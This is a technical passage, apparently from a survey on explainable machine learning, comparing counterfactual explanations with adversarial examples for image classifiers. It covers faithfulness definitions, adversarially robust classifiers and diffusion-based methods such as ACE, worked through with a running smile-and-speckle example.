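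The definition of a counterfactual is also stricter about closeness than that of an adversarial example. An attack still works if the change is slightly larger than necessary, and it may even transfer better to other classifiers. In a counterfactual, an unnecessary change looks like a cause of the decision. If a bank shows a rejected applicant a version of herself with a higher income and a different gender, she will think that gender mattered, even if the system ignores it.

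By this rule, the speckle and watermark edits are both adversarial if ε is large enough, because the person still isn't smiling. Either could also be a counterfactual, since the definition of a counterfactual doesn't mention the true label. But under plain pixel distance, the counterfactual in the running example is the shortest edit, which is mostly speckle. The full smile is too far away to qualify. Freiesleben accepts that looser standards of closeness can still give useful explanations. He leaves open whether a better distance measure would produce fewer adversarial examples.

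Another of his conditions separates the two test cases better. He defines a counterfactual explanation as a presentation of a counterfactual that a human can understand, which excludes the speckle but not the watermark. An attacker cares whether the classifier is wrong about an edited image, but this is a poor filter for explanations, because developers who discarded every counterfactual image that their classifier got wrong would keep the smile edits and lose the evidence about the watermark.

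Freiesleben also separates changes that affect only the model's output from changes that affect what the model is meant to predict. Adding a watermark changes the output without changing the face, so the edit is a good explanation of the model but doesn't show what makes a face a smiling one.

*Counterfactual Training* departs from Freiesleben by using the size of the change to tell adversarial examples from counterfactuals. Its training procedure runs a gradient search from selected training inputs. An intermediate result can serve as an adversarial example as long as every feature has changed by less than ε, whether or not the prediction has flipped. Once the target class reaches a set probability, the result counts as a mature counterfactual. This is convenient for training because one search supplies both, but size is a crude test of whether a change explains a decision. A bold watermark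 would count as a counterfactual, while a very faint copy of it would count as adversarial. A one-pixel attack would also count as a counterfactual because it changes that pixel so much.

### Four accounts of faithfulness

An edit that people understand can still misrepresent the classifier, as the mixed edit of mouth and speckle does. A faithful edit shows what the target classifier responds to, but researchers disagree about how to define this precisely.

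The weakest standard requires only that the classifier assign the edited image to the target class. In *Faithful Model Explanations through Energy-Constrained Conformal Counterfactuals*, Altmeyer, Farmanbar and colleagues (2023) show that very different images can meet this standard. They trained a small network on handwritten digits, to more than 90% test accuracy, and used three methods to turn a 9 into a 7. Wachter's method returned an image almost identical to the original. A method that relies on the network's own uncertainty returned what looked like an adversarial example. REVISE, which searches the compressed space of a separate generative model, returned something much more like a 7. The network gave all three a very high probability of being a 7, so the standard gives no reason to prefer any of them. REVISE's image looks best, but it depends partly on what the generative model learned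 about sevens.

Altmeyer and colleagues call a counterfactual x′ plausible if it is a draw from p(x | y′), the true distribution of inputs in the target class y′. They call it faithful if it is a draw from p_θ(x | y′), the distribution that the classifier's parameters θ imply for that class.

A classifier doesn't normally produce images, so they borrow a way of sampling from energy-based modelling. The energy E(x) is minus the classifier's raw output for the target class, before the outputs become probabilities, and low energy means that an image fits the class well. Sampling starts from a random image and repeats the step

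x ← x − (ε²/2) · ∇E(x) + ε · r

where r is fresh random noise and ε is now a step size that shrinks over time. The gradient term moves the image towards lower energy, and the noise keeps the samples from all ending at the same point. An edited image is more faithful the closer it lies, on average, to a collection of these samples.

Their method, ECCCo, doesn't need to sample during the search. It adds the energy to Wachter's objective:

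minimise over x′: loss(f(x′), y′) + λ₁ · distance(x, x′) + λ₂ · E(x′) + λ₃ · Ω(x′)

The last term, Ω, penalises images to which the classifier could reasonably give several labels. To find those labels, ECCCo runs the classifier on held-out data and scores how badly the true label fits each image. It then sets a cutoff that only a chosen share of these scores exceeds, and for a new image it keeps every label that scores below the cutoff. *Counterfactual Training* leaves Ω out because faithfulness depends mainly on the energy.

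In the running example, the gradient of the score is (1, 3) everywhere. If the energy is minus that score, then, ignoring noise, each step moves the image three times as far along the speckle as along the smile. The samples fill up with speckle, and a clean smile counts as less faithful than a speckled one. Altmeyer and colleagues accept results like this because they want counterfactuals that are only as plausible as the model permits, so that a bad model gives visibly bad ones. But they describe faithfulness as consistency with what the model has learned about the data, and the sampler follows all of a classifier's weights, including any that may be left over from its random start.

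Two classifiers can also make the same decisions but have different energies. Suppose a classifier has one raw output for "smiling" and one for "not smiling", and its probabilities depend only on the difference between them. The output pairs (u + 3v, 0) and (u, −3v) have the same difference, so a classifier with the first pair and a classifier with the second would agree on every image. But sampling the "smiling" class adds speckle in the first classifier, while in the second only the sampling noise affects the speckle. Defenders of the definition could answer that the two networks have learned different things even though they decide alike. That is reasonable if an explanation should describe what a network represents, but most people who ask for a counterfactual want to know about the decision.

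Chowdhury, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Looking in the Mirror*, interpret the same definition in a way that avoids this ambiguity. On their reading, a classifier learns an encoding of images into features and a set of boundaries between classes, and a faithful counterfactual should correspond to both. They take an image's features from the classifier itself and move them straight across the boundary between the original and target classes. The features reach the boundary halfway along and end at their mirror image on the other side, where the two classes have swapped probabilities. The direction depends only on the difference between the two classes' weights.

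A separate network must still turn the new features back into a picture. When Chowdhury and colleagues trained it with the usual penalty on distance from the original, it began to flip the classifier's answer by adding imperceptible noise. They replaced the penalty with one that keeps distances between pictures proportional to distances between features. The failure suggests that working inside the classifier's own feature space doesn't guarantee a readable edit.

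Bender and colleagues (2025) make realism part of faithfulness, which they call fidelity. The change must be plausible in practice, and the classifier must respond to it strongly and flip its answer. The strength of the response depends on the unit used to measure the change. In the running example, the classifier responds more strongly to the speckle per unit of pixel length, but more strongly to the smile per standard deviation among real portraits. The watermark edit meets the standard with either unit, because some real portraits carry watermarks and the classifier responds strongly to them.

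Bender, Kunz and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models*, turn this into three conditions:

- Realism: the counterfactual image lies on the image manifold.
- Stability: every realistic image within a small radius of it also receives the target class.
- Alignment: the change points along w, the direction at right angles to the local decision boundary, so that |cos(x − x′, w)| is close to 1.

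If we measure the running example in pixel length, no edit that flips the answer is both realistic and aligned with w. The full smile has a cosine of only 0.32 with w. The shortest edit has a cosine of 1, but its speckle is far too strong to be realistic. In units of standard deviations, w becomes (1, 0.03) and the smile's cosine is above 0.999. An edit can therefore meet these conditions only if the space in which we measure the angle reflects how real images vary.

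The stability condition guards against an isolated quirk of the classifier among realistic images. To meet it, an edit has to go past the boundary. For a radius of 0.2, the smile must grow to about 1.2, so the result is no longer the closest input that flips the answer, and Freiesleben's definition requires the closest one. The condition covers only realistic neighbours, so an unrealistic change can still flip the answer back. With the smile at 1.2, the score is 0.2, and a speckle of length 0.07 is enough to do this.

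### When an explanation leaves out what nobody can see

The full smile is readable and flips the answer by itself, but it leaves out the speckle, which makes up most of the gradient. This conflict led Ilyas and colleagues to doubt that explanations can be both readable and faithful.

One reply is that an explanation should describe how the classifier behaves on realistic images. The running example's classifier sorts those by the mouth, although other changes to an image can also change its output. The reply fails for the averaging classifier of Tsipras and colleagues, which depends on weak features even on realistic images. It is also less convincing if the classifier is used to protect something valuable, because attackers don't limit themselves to realistic images.

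Another reply is that a partial explanation is acceptable if it is labeled as partial. Browne and Swift cite Miller's survey of how people explain things to one another, which found that people rarely give the complete cause of an event. A counterfactual image has no obvious place for that label, so it needs a caption. For the running example, the caption could state that the smile is enough to flip the classifier's answer and that an invisible pattern a third as long would flip it too. Without the second fact, viewers may conclude that the classifier is hard to fool.

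Bender and colleagues (2026) suggest that an explainer should return several counterfactuals, one for each direction on which the local decision depends. This gives a fuller account, but an edit to only one feature may not flip the classifier's answer. They tested a blond-hair classifier whose training data tied hair colour to sex in 98% of images. Edits that changed only one of the two made the cues conflict, and the answer flipped about half the time. Separate edits also fit poorly with their alignment condition. If a classifier gives equal weight to two orthogonal features, an edit to either one has a cosine of only 0.71 with w.

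A partial explanation is still different from a false one. The full smile flips the answer without any speckle, so the change the viewer sees is a sufficient cause, even if it isn't the only one. The mixed edit, with 0.4 of smile and 0.2 of speckle, would not flip the answer without the speckle, which the viewer can't see.

### When plausible and faithful come apart

With the watermark classifier, the edit that looks most like a real smiling portrait may hide what the classifier uses. Suppose its score is

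s = 0.2·u + 2·m − 1

where u is again the smile and m is 1 if the portrait carries the watermark and 0 if it doesn't. It answers "smiling" when s is at least 0. Take an unsmiling portrait with u = −1 and no watermark.

| Edit | Score | Answer | Does the person look as if they are smiling? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −1.2 | Not smiling | No |
| Smile added (u = 1) | −0.8 | Not smiling | Yes |
| Watermark added | 0.8 | Smiling | No |
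| Both added | 1.2 | Smiling | Yes |

Adding only the watermark shows what the classifier responds to, but the image isn't a plausible member of the class because the person isn't smiling. Adding both the watermark and a smile gives a plausible image that also changes the classifier's prediction. A generative model trained on the agency's portraits would tend to produce this version, since smiles and watermarks go together in those portraits. Most viewers would then attribute the changed prediction to the smile, even though adding a smile alone doesn't change it.

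Bender and colleagues found a similar case in photographs, with a classifier that separates freight cars from passenger cars. The classifier relied partly on a central view down a receding railway track. Edits that strengthened this feature often left no car in the picture, and the classifier labeled the empty track a freight car. Such an image can be realistic without showing a plausible freight car, and it reveals a shortcut that a convincing freight car would have hidden. The evidence is imperfect because these edits often rearranged the whole scene instead of only adding track.

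Under the definitions of Altmeyer and colleagues, faithful counterfactuals are also plausible when the distribution implied by the classifier matches the true one. They put faithfulness first, so plausibility has to come from what the classifier has learned. *Counterfactual Training* defines a classifier's explanatory capacity as the extent to which its faithful counterfactuals are also plausible and respect any limits on which features can change. By that standard, the remedy for the unsmiling portrait with a watermark is to retrain the classifier, because drawing a better smile would only hide the classifier's fault.

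## Counterfactuals from adversarially robust classifiers

Unlike ordinary training, adversarial training penalises a classifier for relying on the speckle, because it trains the classifier to correctly label images that an attack has already altered. Running the gradient search on a classifier trained this way tends to produce edits that people can recognise, even without a generative model.

### Training on attacked images

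Ordinary training lowers the average loss over the training images. Adversarial training, in the form that Mądry and colleagues established, lowers the average of the worst loss that an attacker could cause:

minimise over θ: average over (x, y) of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of loss(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

Here θ is the classifier's weights, y is the correct label, and δ is a change to the image x of length at most ε. Each update first uses projected gradient descent to search for a δ that raises the loss with the weights fixed, then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on x + δ. *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier* (Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues, 2019) used seven attack steps per update, so each update took about eight gradient computations instead of one. With pixel values from 0 to 1, the paper allowed changes of length up to 0.5 on CIFAR-10 and 3 on ImageNet.

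Adversarial training also changes the weights that ordinary training leaves unchanged, because the attack pushes images along directions in which they don't normally vary.

In the running example, the attacker's problem has an exact solution. Let y be +1 for a smiling portrait and −1 for an unsmiling one, so the classifier is right when y·s is positive. The most damaging change of length ε is parallel to w and lowers y·s by ε‖w‖. Adversarial training of this classifier is therefore ordinary training with y·s − ε‖w‖ in place of y·s. If ε is 0.1, the attacker can lower y·s by 0.32 when the weights are (1, 3), but only by 0.1 when they are (1, 0).

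Whether the speckle is worth that price depends on how well it predicts the class. Suppose its class means lie 0.0003 either side of zero, which is the case where ordinary training does best with a weight of 3. Setting the derivative of the average loss with respect to the speckle's weight w_v to zero gives, for a loss such as cross-entropy,

|w_v| / ‖w‖ ≤ 0.0003 / ε

With ε at 0.1 and the mouth's weight kept at 1, the speckle's weight is at most about 0.003. The table shows how the shortest step that raises the score by 1 changes as the speckle's weight falls.

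| Weight on v | Change along u | Change along v | Pixel length | Standard deviations along v | Off-manifold share of the squared gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.32 | 30 | 90% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.71 | 50 | 50% |
| 0.1 | 0.99 | 0.099 | 1.00 | 10 | 1% |
| 0.003 | 1.00 | 0.003 | 1.00 | 0.3 | 0.0009% |

As the classifier becomes more robust, the speckle gets stronger before it disappears. At a weight of 1, the classifier responds less to each unit of speckle, so the search has to add more of it. A slightly robust classifier can therefore produce a worse-looking edit than an ordinary one.

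Adversarial training also suppresses useful evidence. If the speckle predicted smiling as well as the mouth did, with class means at 0.01 and −0.01, the bound would be 0.01/0.1, so its weight would be at most about 0.1, compared with 100 in ordinary training. The ordinary classifier would use both cues and get about 92% of portraits right, while the robust one would get about 84% because it would rely almost entirely on the mouth.

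### Drawing with a robust classifier

Tsipras and colleagues noticed that attacks on a robust classifier make an image look like the wrong class. Santurkar and colleagues used this effect to edit photographs. They adversarially trained a ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, and then ran targeted projected gradient descent on its class score. The edited photographs came to resemble the target class.

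These edits are much larger than the perturbations used in training. On a nine-class subset of ImageNet, the training attacks had a length of at most 3.5, while the drawing runs took 500 steps of length 1 with a limit of 300 on the total change. Two images of the size used can be at most 388 apart, so the limit hardly constrained the search. The min-max objective gives no guarantee for changes this large, so the evidence that the gradient stays readable along the way is empirical.

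Santurkar and colleagues generated images by starting from blurry random seeds with the average colours and layout of a class, then changing them to raise the classifier's score for that class. On ImageNet, the results beat BigGAN, a leading image generator at the time, on the Inception Score (259 against 233), which rewards images that a standard network classifies confidently. They did much worse on the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares generated and real images statistically (36.0 against 7.4, where lower is better). Santurkar and colleagues suggest that their images are essentially adversarial examples that transfer to the network used to compute the Inception Score. So even when an edit is easy to recognise, part of a classifier's confidence in it may come from patterns that people can't see.

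They trained a robust classifier to tell horses from zebras and used it to turn zebras into horses. One version, trained against attacks that limit the change to each pixel value, seemed to have associated "horse" with blue sky, and its edits did not produce plausible horses. These edits are still useful as counterfactuals because they expose the classifier's apparent use of blue sky as a shortcut.

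### Counterfactuals under a fixed budget

Augustin, Meinke and Hein (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness on In- and Out-Distribution Improves Explainability*, applied the idea to counterfactual explanations. They wanted the classifier itself to learn which changes are meaningful, without a generative model imposing them. Their definition differs from Wachter's because it fixes how far the image may move and asks for the highest confidence within that budget:

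maximise over x′: p(target class | x′), provided that ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε and x′ is a valid image

A fixed budget allows a fair comparison between classifiers, although the result is usually not the closest image that flips the answer. In the running example with a budget of 1, the ordinary classifier's best edit is (0.32, 0.95), which is mostly speckle and raises the score by 3.16. The adversarially trained classifier's best edit is almost exactly the full smile and raises its score by only 1.

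Augustin and colleagues saw the same contrast in photographs. On an ordinary classifier, the search reached very high confidence almost immediately by adding high-frequency noise, without producing any features of the target class. On robust classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, recognisable features such as pointed ears for cats, wheels for cars and antlers for deer appeared as the budget grew from 0.5 to 3, and were already visible at 1.

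Their own training method, RATIO, adds a second min-max term. An adversarially trained classifier can still be very confident about an image that contains none of its classes. RATIO therefore also attacks unrelated images during training and teaches the classifier to give every class equal probability on them:

minimise over θ: average over (x, y) of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε_i of loss(f_θ(x + δ), y) ] + λ · average over unrelated x of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε_o of loss(f_θ(x + δ), uniform) ]

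The classifier then tends to be highly confident only when an image has visible features of the class. For CIFAR-10, the unrelated images came from a collection of 80 million small pictures, and ε_o was 1. The extra term also recovered some of the accuracy that is usually lost in robust training.

| Training on CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attacks of length 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96.2% | 0.0% |
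| Adversarial, ε = 0.5 | 90.8% | 70.4% |
| Adversarial, ε = 0.25 | 94.0% | 65.0% |
| RATIO, ε_i = 0.5 | 91.1% | 73.3% |
| RATIO, ε_i = 0.25 | 93.5% | 70.5% |

RATIO had an advantage over plain adversarial training on photographed house numbers and on images from outside the classes, but its counterfactuals of CIFAR-10 photographs were not clearly better. Augustin and colleagues judged the edits by eye, and they admit that misaligned features often make the images for the ImageNet subset recognizable as synthetic.

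### Choosing how to measure the change

A budget in Euclidean length has a drawback on larger photographs. Boreiko, Augustin and colleagues (2022), in *Sparse Visual Counterfactual Explanations in Image Space*, found that the edits changed the whole picture, including background that had nothing to do with the object. They blame the distance and propose a different one from the same family,

‖δ‖_p = (|δ_1|^p + … + |δ_d|^p)^(1/p)

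where p = 2 is the Euclidean length, p = 1 is the sum of absolute changes, and their choice is p = 1.5.

The effect of p is easiest to see when the score is linear in the pixels. If g_i is the gradient for pixel value i, the size of the best change under an ℓp budget is proportional to |g_i|^(1/(p−1)), until the pixel reaches black or white. A pixel with a tenth of another's gradient therefore changes a tenth as much at p = 2, where the exponent is 1, and a hundredth as much at p = 1.5, where the exponent is 2. As p approaches 1, the whole budget goes to the pixels with the largest gradients.

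Suppose 1,000 values on the object have a gradient of 1 and 100,000 in the background have a gradient of 0.1. With p = 2, 91% of the total change lands in the background, because there are so many small changes there. With p = 1.5, half of it does. With p = 1, none does, but the search pushes a few pixels to extreme colours. Boreiko and colleagues saw this as coloured dots on a dung beetle.

Projected gradient descent needs a quick way to bring an image back inside the budget, and none is available for p = 1.5. They use a Frank–Wolfe search instead. At each step it finds the allowed image s that would be best if the score were linear, then moves part of the way there:

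x′ ← (1 − γ)x′ + γs

A point between two allowed images is also allowed, so no projection is necessary. Their version adapts γ as it goes.

Boreiko and colleagues edited 94 images with each of the three distances, using a robust ImageNet classifier, and asked 18 machine-learning researchers to judge the edits.

| Distance | Realistic | Adds meaningful features | Subtle but understandable |
|---|---|---|---|
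| p = 1 | 23.5% | 37.5% | 34.7% |
| p = 1.5 | 38.2% | 63.1% | 49.1% |
| p = 2 | 33.8% | 64.0% | 41.5% |

The gains over p = 2 in realism and subtlety are statistically significant but modest. Even the best method's images looked realistic in fewer than 40% of judgements.

Robust training is still necessary whatever distance is chosen. On an ordinary ResNet-50, the p = 1.5 search reached high confidence without adding any meaningful feature. When the search started from test photographs, the ordinary classifier's edits had an FID of 9.4 and the robust classifier's 6.9 (lower is better). The gap was small because an invisible edit leaves a realistic photograph realistic. Boreiko and colleagues therefore also started from images outside the normal data, where a good edit has to change a lot. From those images, the ordinary classifier's edits scored 50.3 and the robust classifier's 22.6.

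### Why robust gradients are readable

*MAGIC* (2022), which synthesises images with a classifier trained against only small attacks, reports that Kim and colleagues conjectured that adversarial training keeps gradients close to the image manifold. Srinivas and colleagues made this idea precise with a theorem that equates two ratios. The first measures a gradient's alignment with the manifold as the fraction of its squared length that lies off the manifold. The second measures a score's off-manifold robustness as the fraction of its squared response to noise that comes from off-manifold noise. Lower values are better for both.

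Let g be the gradient of the score at a realistic image, g_off its part perpendicular to the manifold, and n very small random noise whose components are independent with variance σ². The noise changes the score by g·n, and the average of (g·n)² is σ²‖g‖². The off-manifold part of the noise changes the score only through g_off, so the average squared change from that part is σ²‖g_off‖². Dividing this by σ²‖g‖² gives ‖g_off‖² / ‖g‖², the off-manifold share of the gradient.

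The theorem doesn't explain why robust training should make a classifier robust off the manifold in particular, since the attacker can perturb an image in any direction. Srinivas and colleagues argue that the difference comes from the rest of the objective. The argument is easier to see in a simpler form of robust training, which adds a penalty λ‖g‖² to the ordinary loss. The penalty splits into λ‖g_on‖² + λ‖g_off‖², where g_on and g_off are the parts of the gradient g along the manifold and perpendicular to it. Shrinking g_on makes it harder to fit the training images, which differ along the manifold, but shrinking g_off does not. They acknowledge that this is not a rigorous proof for neural networks.

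Being on the manifold is also not quite enough for a readable gradient. Portraits vary realistically in their backgrounds, but if the background has nothing to do with smiling, a gradient full of background would explain little. Srinivas and colleagues call the parts of an image that carry information about the class the signal and the rest the distractor. They prove that the gradient of the best possible classifier lies on the signal manifold, the set of variations in the signal alone. With equally common classes, that gradient is

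∇ log p(y | x) = ∇ log p(x | y) − Σ_j p(j | x) · ∇ log p(x | j)

The distractor contributes the same amount to ∇ log p(x | j) for every class j. Since the probabilities p(j | x) sum to 1, the subtraction removes it.

The signal includes anything that correlates with the label in the data, including the photo agency's watermark. Robust training does not specifically discourage a classifier from using a visible shortcut like this. That is useful for explanation, because the counterfactual image can still show the shortcut.

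### Too little and too much robustness

Srinivas and colleagues tested the account on CIFAR-10 by training increasingly robust classifiers with several training methods. They estimated the manifold with an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and rebuilds it, which gave 128 on-manifold directions out of 3,072 at each image. They then added noise of a fixed size along or off the manifold and measured how much the classifier's output changed. To judge how readable a gradient was, they measured its visual similarity to the direction in which a diffusion model would change the image to make it more probable.

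They found three regimes:

- Under weak robustness, the classifier is accurate but responds more to off-manifold noise than to on-manifold noise, and its gradients look like static.
- Under what they call Bayes-aligned robustness, the response to off-manifold noise has dropped below the response to on-manifold noise, which has barely changed. The classifier is still accurate, and its gradients are at their most readable.
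- Under excessive robustness, the response to on-manifold noise falls too. Accuracy drops steeply with it, and the gradients become less readable again.

The running example shows how the last regime arises. If the mouth's class means are 1 and −1 and the speckle carries no information, an attacker with a budget above 1 can undo the average difference between the classes. The best linear classifier then sets both weights to zero, so it no longer responds to the smile.

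Boreiko and colleagues found a similar pattern when they trained CIFAR-10 classifiers against attacks of different radii. A radius of 0.1 was too small for good counterfactuals, radii from 0.25 to 0.75 gave similar-looking results, and a radius of 1 produced more artefacts. Clean accuracy fell from 91.6% at the smallest radius to 80.6% at the largest. The five classifiers have nearly the same FID scores, so the comparison of image quality relies mostly on example images. The evidence from Srinivas and colleagues is more systematic, but it relies on an autoencoder to estimate the manifold and a diffusion model to define a good gradient.

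### The cost in accuracy

At the best trade-offs between robustness and accuracy, robust classifiers lose two or three percentage points of accuracy on CIFAR-10. The loss is larger on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. Boreiko and colleagues used an ordinary ResNet-50 with 76.0% accuracy and an adversarially trained one with 57.9%.

Newer robust classifiers have narrowed the accuracy gap with ordinary classifiers but not closed it. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 30 robust ImageNet classifiers with ordinary ones. The robust classifiers averaged 73.1% clean accuracy, 8.5 points below ordinary classifiers of the same design and 17.9 points below the best ordinary classifier, at 91.0%. The ten most robust averaged 77.9%, 13.1 points below the best ordinary classifier. One robust classifier beat its ordinary counterpart, by 0.4 points. The 8.5-point gap may understate the loss of accuracy,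 because Bunzel took the ordinary classifiers' accuracies from the original training recipes and not from later, improved ones. The latest robust models in the comparison date from 2024.

Robustness to small attacks also doesn't guarantee that a classifier divides images into classes as people do. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) took four robust ImageNet classifiers and searched BigGAN's inputs for images that two of the classifiers would confidently label as different classes. They made 1,008 such images and asked 60 people to choose between the two labels. Each classifier matched people's choices about half the time (48.6% to 51.3%), whereas the majority view of other participants matched those choices at least 85% of the time.

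The average had to be about one half, because the two classifiers always disagree on these images and every answer matches exactly one of them. The result does show that none of the four classifiers was consistently the one that agreed with people. Another 17 robust classifiers provide a better test, since Reznik and colleagues hadn't used them to make the images. These matched people's choices 67.3% of the time, while participants agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. A search on a robust classifier can therefore still end at an image that the classifier assigns to the target class but most people don't.

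### Which classifier the image explains

A counterfactual image made this way explains the robust classifier. Boreiko and colleagues worked without a generative model so that only the classifier would shape the edit. But most classifiers in use were trained in the ordinary way, and a robust copy trained on the same data is a different model. The two ResNet-50s have accuracies of 76.0% and 57.9%, so they must give different answers on at least 18% of the test images.

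When Boreiko and colleagues edited photographs towards the class "granny smith", a kind of apple, text-like marks kept appearing. Hardly any of the training images for that class contained ordinary text, but 90 of the 1,300 had a watermark, and 53 of those came from the photo agency iStockphoto. To test whether the classifier had learned to associate the watermark with the class, they added iStockphoto's watermark to test images and measured precision, the share of images classified as "granny smith" that really belong to the class.

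| Classifier | Precision without watermark | Precision with watermark |
|---|---|---|
| Robust ResNet-50 | 61.1% | 43.8% |
| Ordinary ResNet-50 | 90.3% | 53.2% |
| EfficientNet-B7, trained on much more data | 90.3% | 68.3% |

The shortcut found through the robust classifier also affected the ordinary ones, and the ordinary ResNet-50 lost more precision than the robust one. In another case, the search edited an image of a coral reef. It added a shark when the target was "tiger shark", but only a grid when the target was "white shark". Many training photographs of white sharks show parts of the cages that protect divers. The main paper does not report a matching test of the grid on ordinary classifiers.

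Anyone who wants to use a robust classifier as a stand-in can run such a test on the classifier actually in use. In the running example, the full smile found on the robust classifier also raises the ordinary classifier's score by 1 and flips its answer. If the ordinary classifier relied instead on a speckle that predicts the class, the smile might not flip its answer, and no counterfactual from the robust classifier would reveal why. Visible shortcuts can carry over from one classifier to the other, but adversarial training removes reliance on invisible patterns by design, so the robust classifier can't show how much the ordinary one depends on them.

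Robust classifiers are also useful when they aren't the model being explained. *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance* (2022) uses one to steer a diffusion model, and other methods use one to correct an ordinary classifier's gradient or to measure distances between images. Jeanneret and colleagues consider direct pixel attacks impractical for a classifier that can't be retrained, so they put a diffusion model between the search and the classifier.

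## Attacking the classifier through a diffusion denoiser

Jeanneret and colleagues' method, Adversarial Counterfactual Explanations (ACE), runs an ordinary adversarial attack on the diffusion model and the target classifier together, so a change lowers the loss only if it survives being noised and denoised. This favours larger and more recognisable changes. The method leaves the classifier's weights and accuracy unchanged.

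### The search and the repainting

Let F_τ(x′) stand for the image x′ after the diffusion model has noised it to level τ and denoised it again. ACE's objective is Wachter's with this filter in front of the classifier:

minimise over x′: loss(f(F_τ(x′)), y′) + λ · distance(x′, x)

One update of the search goes as follows:

1. Add noise to the current image x′ in a single jump to level τ.
2. Denoise it step by step, with a little fresh noise at each step, until it is clean.
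3. Run the classifier on the clean image and compute the cross-entropy loss for the target class.
4. Send the gradient of the loss back through the classifier and all the denoising steps to x′, and add the gradient of the distance term.
5. Move every pixel value of x′ by a small fixed amount against the sign of its gradient, as in projected gradient descent.

The search repeats this 50 times, with new noise each time and no cap on the total change. Taking the sign in the last step isn't essential. Plain gradient descent and the Carlini–Wagner attack worked as well, but needed twice as many updates.

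Backpropagating through a full diffusion schedule would take a lot of compute, so Jeanneret and colleagues use a shortened one, which covers the same noise levels in fewer, larger steps but somewhat reduces image quality. For CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, the shortened schedule has 50 steps, and ACE adds only 5 steps of noise. Since the search never needs heavy noise, they trained their model of street scenes on only the lowest quarter of the noise levels. As a result, that model can't generate an image from pure noise.

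The search produces an image called the pre-explanation. It usually needs tidying because the denoiser redraws the whole picture and may, for example, change the hairstyle when the target is "smiling". ACE therefore makes a mask of the places where the edit may show. It adds up the absolute differences between the pre-explanation and the original over the three colour channels and divides by the largest sum. It then widens the marked areas with a square of 15 by 15 pixels and keeps whatever exceeds a threshold, 0.15 for CelebA.

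Then the diffusion model noises and denoises the pre-explanation again. Before each denoising step, ACE replaces everything outside the mask with an equally noisy copy of the original photograph. The model redraws the mouth to fit the surrounding face, and the hair and background come from the original. The technique adapts RePaint, a method for filling in missing parts of a picture.

### What the denoiser does to the gradient

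By the chain rule, the gradient that reaches x′ is the classifier's gradient multiplied by the transpose of the filter's Jacobian, the matrix that records how much each output pixel changes when each input pixel changes. If the filter erases a pattern, the Jacobian maps that pattern to nearly zero, so the gradient at x′ has almost no component along it.

For normally distributed (Gaussian) data there is an exact formula. Suppose we add independent noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value, and look for the denoiser with the smallest average squared error. As Wang and Pehlevan (2025), in *An Analytical Theory of Spectral Bias in the Learning Dynamics of Diffusion Models*, explain, this denoiser takes the noisy image's departure from the average image and multiplies it, direction by direction, by

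variance / (variance + σ²)

where the variance is that of clean images along the direction. Directions with much more variance than the noise pass almost unchanged, and the denoiser nearly erases directions with much less. *Spectral Analysis of Diffusion Models with Application to Schedule Design* (2025) gives the same formula in the notation of diffusion models, where σ² corresponds to (1 − ᾱ_t)/ᾱ_t.

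In the running example, the smile u has variance 1 and the speckle v has variance 0.0001. With σ = 0.1, the factors are 1/1.01 = 0.99 for the smile and 0.0001/0.0101 = 0.0099 for the speckle. Multiplying the classifier's gradient of (1, 3) by these factors gives a gradient of (0.99, 0.03) with respect to the photograph.

Take an unsmiling portrait with u = −1 and v = 0, so that its score is −1. After denoising, the score is −0.99. The shortest change that brings the denoised score up to 0 is

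0.99 · (0.99, 0.03) / (0.99² + 0.03²) ≈ (1.00, 0.03)

and denoising turns this into (0.99, 0.0003). The edit that reaches the classifier is therefore about one standard deviation of smile and 0.03 standard deviations of speckle. The shortest edit without the filter, (0.1, 0.3), would raise the denoised score by only 0.11, and the answer would stay "not smiling".

Adversarial training led to nearly the same smile by cutting the speckle's weight to 0.003. Here the weight is still 3.

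ACE takes several random denoising steps, whereas this calculation takes one. For Gaussian data, the overall factors are the same on average, but the random steps scatter the results around that average.

Photographs aren't Gaussian, but there is a more general version of the formula. If p is the distribution of noisy images, the best estimate of the clean image is x + σ²∇log p(x), a result known as Tweedie's formula. *On the spectral properties of generative denoiser Jacobians* (2026) differentiates it to connect the ideal denoiser's Jacobian with the uncertainty about the clean image:

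J = covariance of the clean image, given the noisy one / σ²

So the filter passes a direction to the extent that the clean image could still vary along it once we have seen the noisy one. A noisy portrait leaves us somewhat unsure how wide the smile is but almost certain how much speckle the clean image has, because portraits never have much. In the running example, the remaining variance of the smile is 0.0099, and dividing it by σ² gives 0.99 again.

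These directions depend on the image. *Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations* (2023) found that trained denoisers shrink an image along patterns shaped by its geometric features. The survey *Denoising* (2024) states that when the noise is small and realistic images lie close to a thin manifold, denoising amounts to a projection onto the manifold's local tangent. That would remove the off-manifold part of the gradient and keep the rest.

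Bender and colleagues use the same denoising filter in their own method and also tested the method without it. Their test images show a square on a plain background, and their classifier relies on the brightness of the background. With the filter, every attempted edit flipped the classifier's answer, and 96.1% of those flips also worked on a separately trained imitation of the classifier. Without it, 48.5% of the edits flipped the answer, and 41.4% of those flips also worked on the imitation. The rest of the method stayed the same, so the filter accounts for the difference, at least on these very simple images.

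### How much noise to add

The filter works in the example because σ is well above one standard deviation, 0.01, and well below the other, 1. The table shows the same portrait at other noise levels, with each edit given as (change along u, change along v).

| σ | Factor for u | Factor for v | Shortest edit | Edit after denoising | Speckle after denoising, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
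| 0 | 1 | 1 | (0.10, 0.30) | (0.10, 0.30) | 30 |
| 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.5 | (0.31, 0.46) | (0.31, 0.23) | 23 |
| 0.1 | 0.99 | 0.0099 | (1.00, 0.03) | (0.99, 0.0003) | 0.03 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.0001 | (1.00, 0.0006) | (0.50, 0.0000) | below 0.001 |

At σ = 0.01, the denoiser only halves the speckle, and the search compensates by adding more than it would without the denoiser. Slightly robust training had the same effect.

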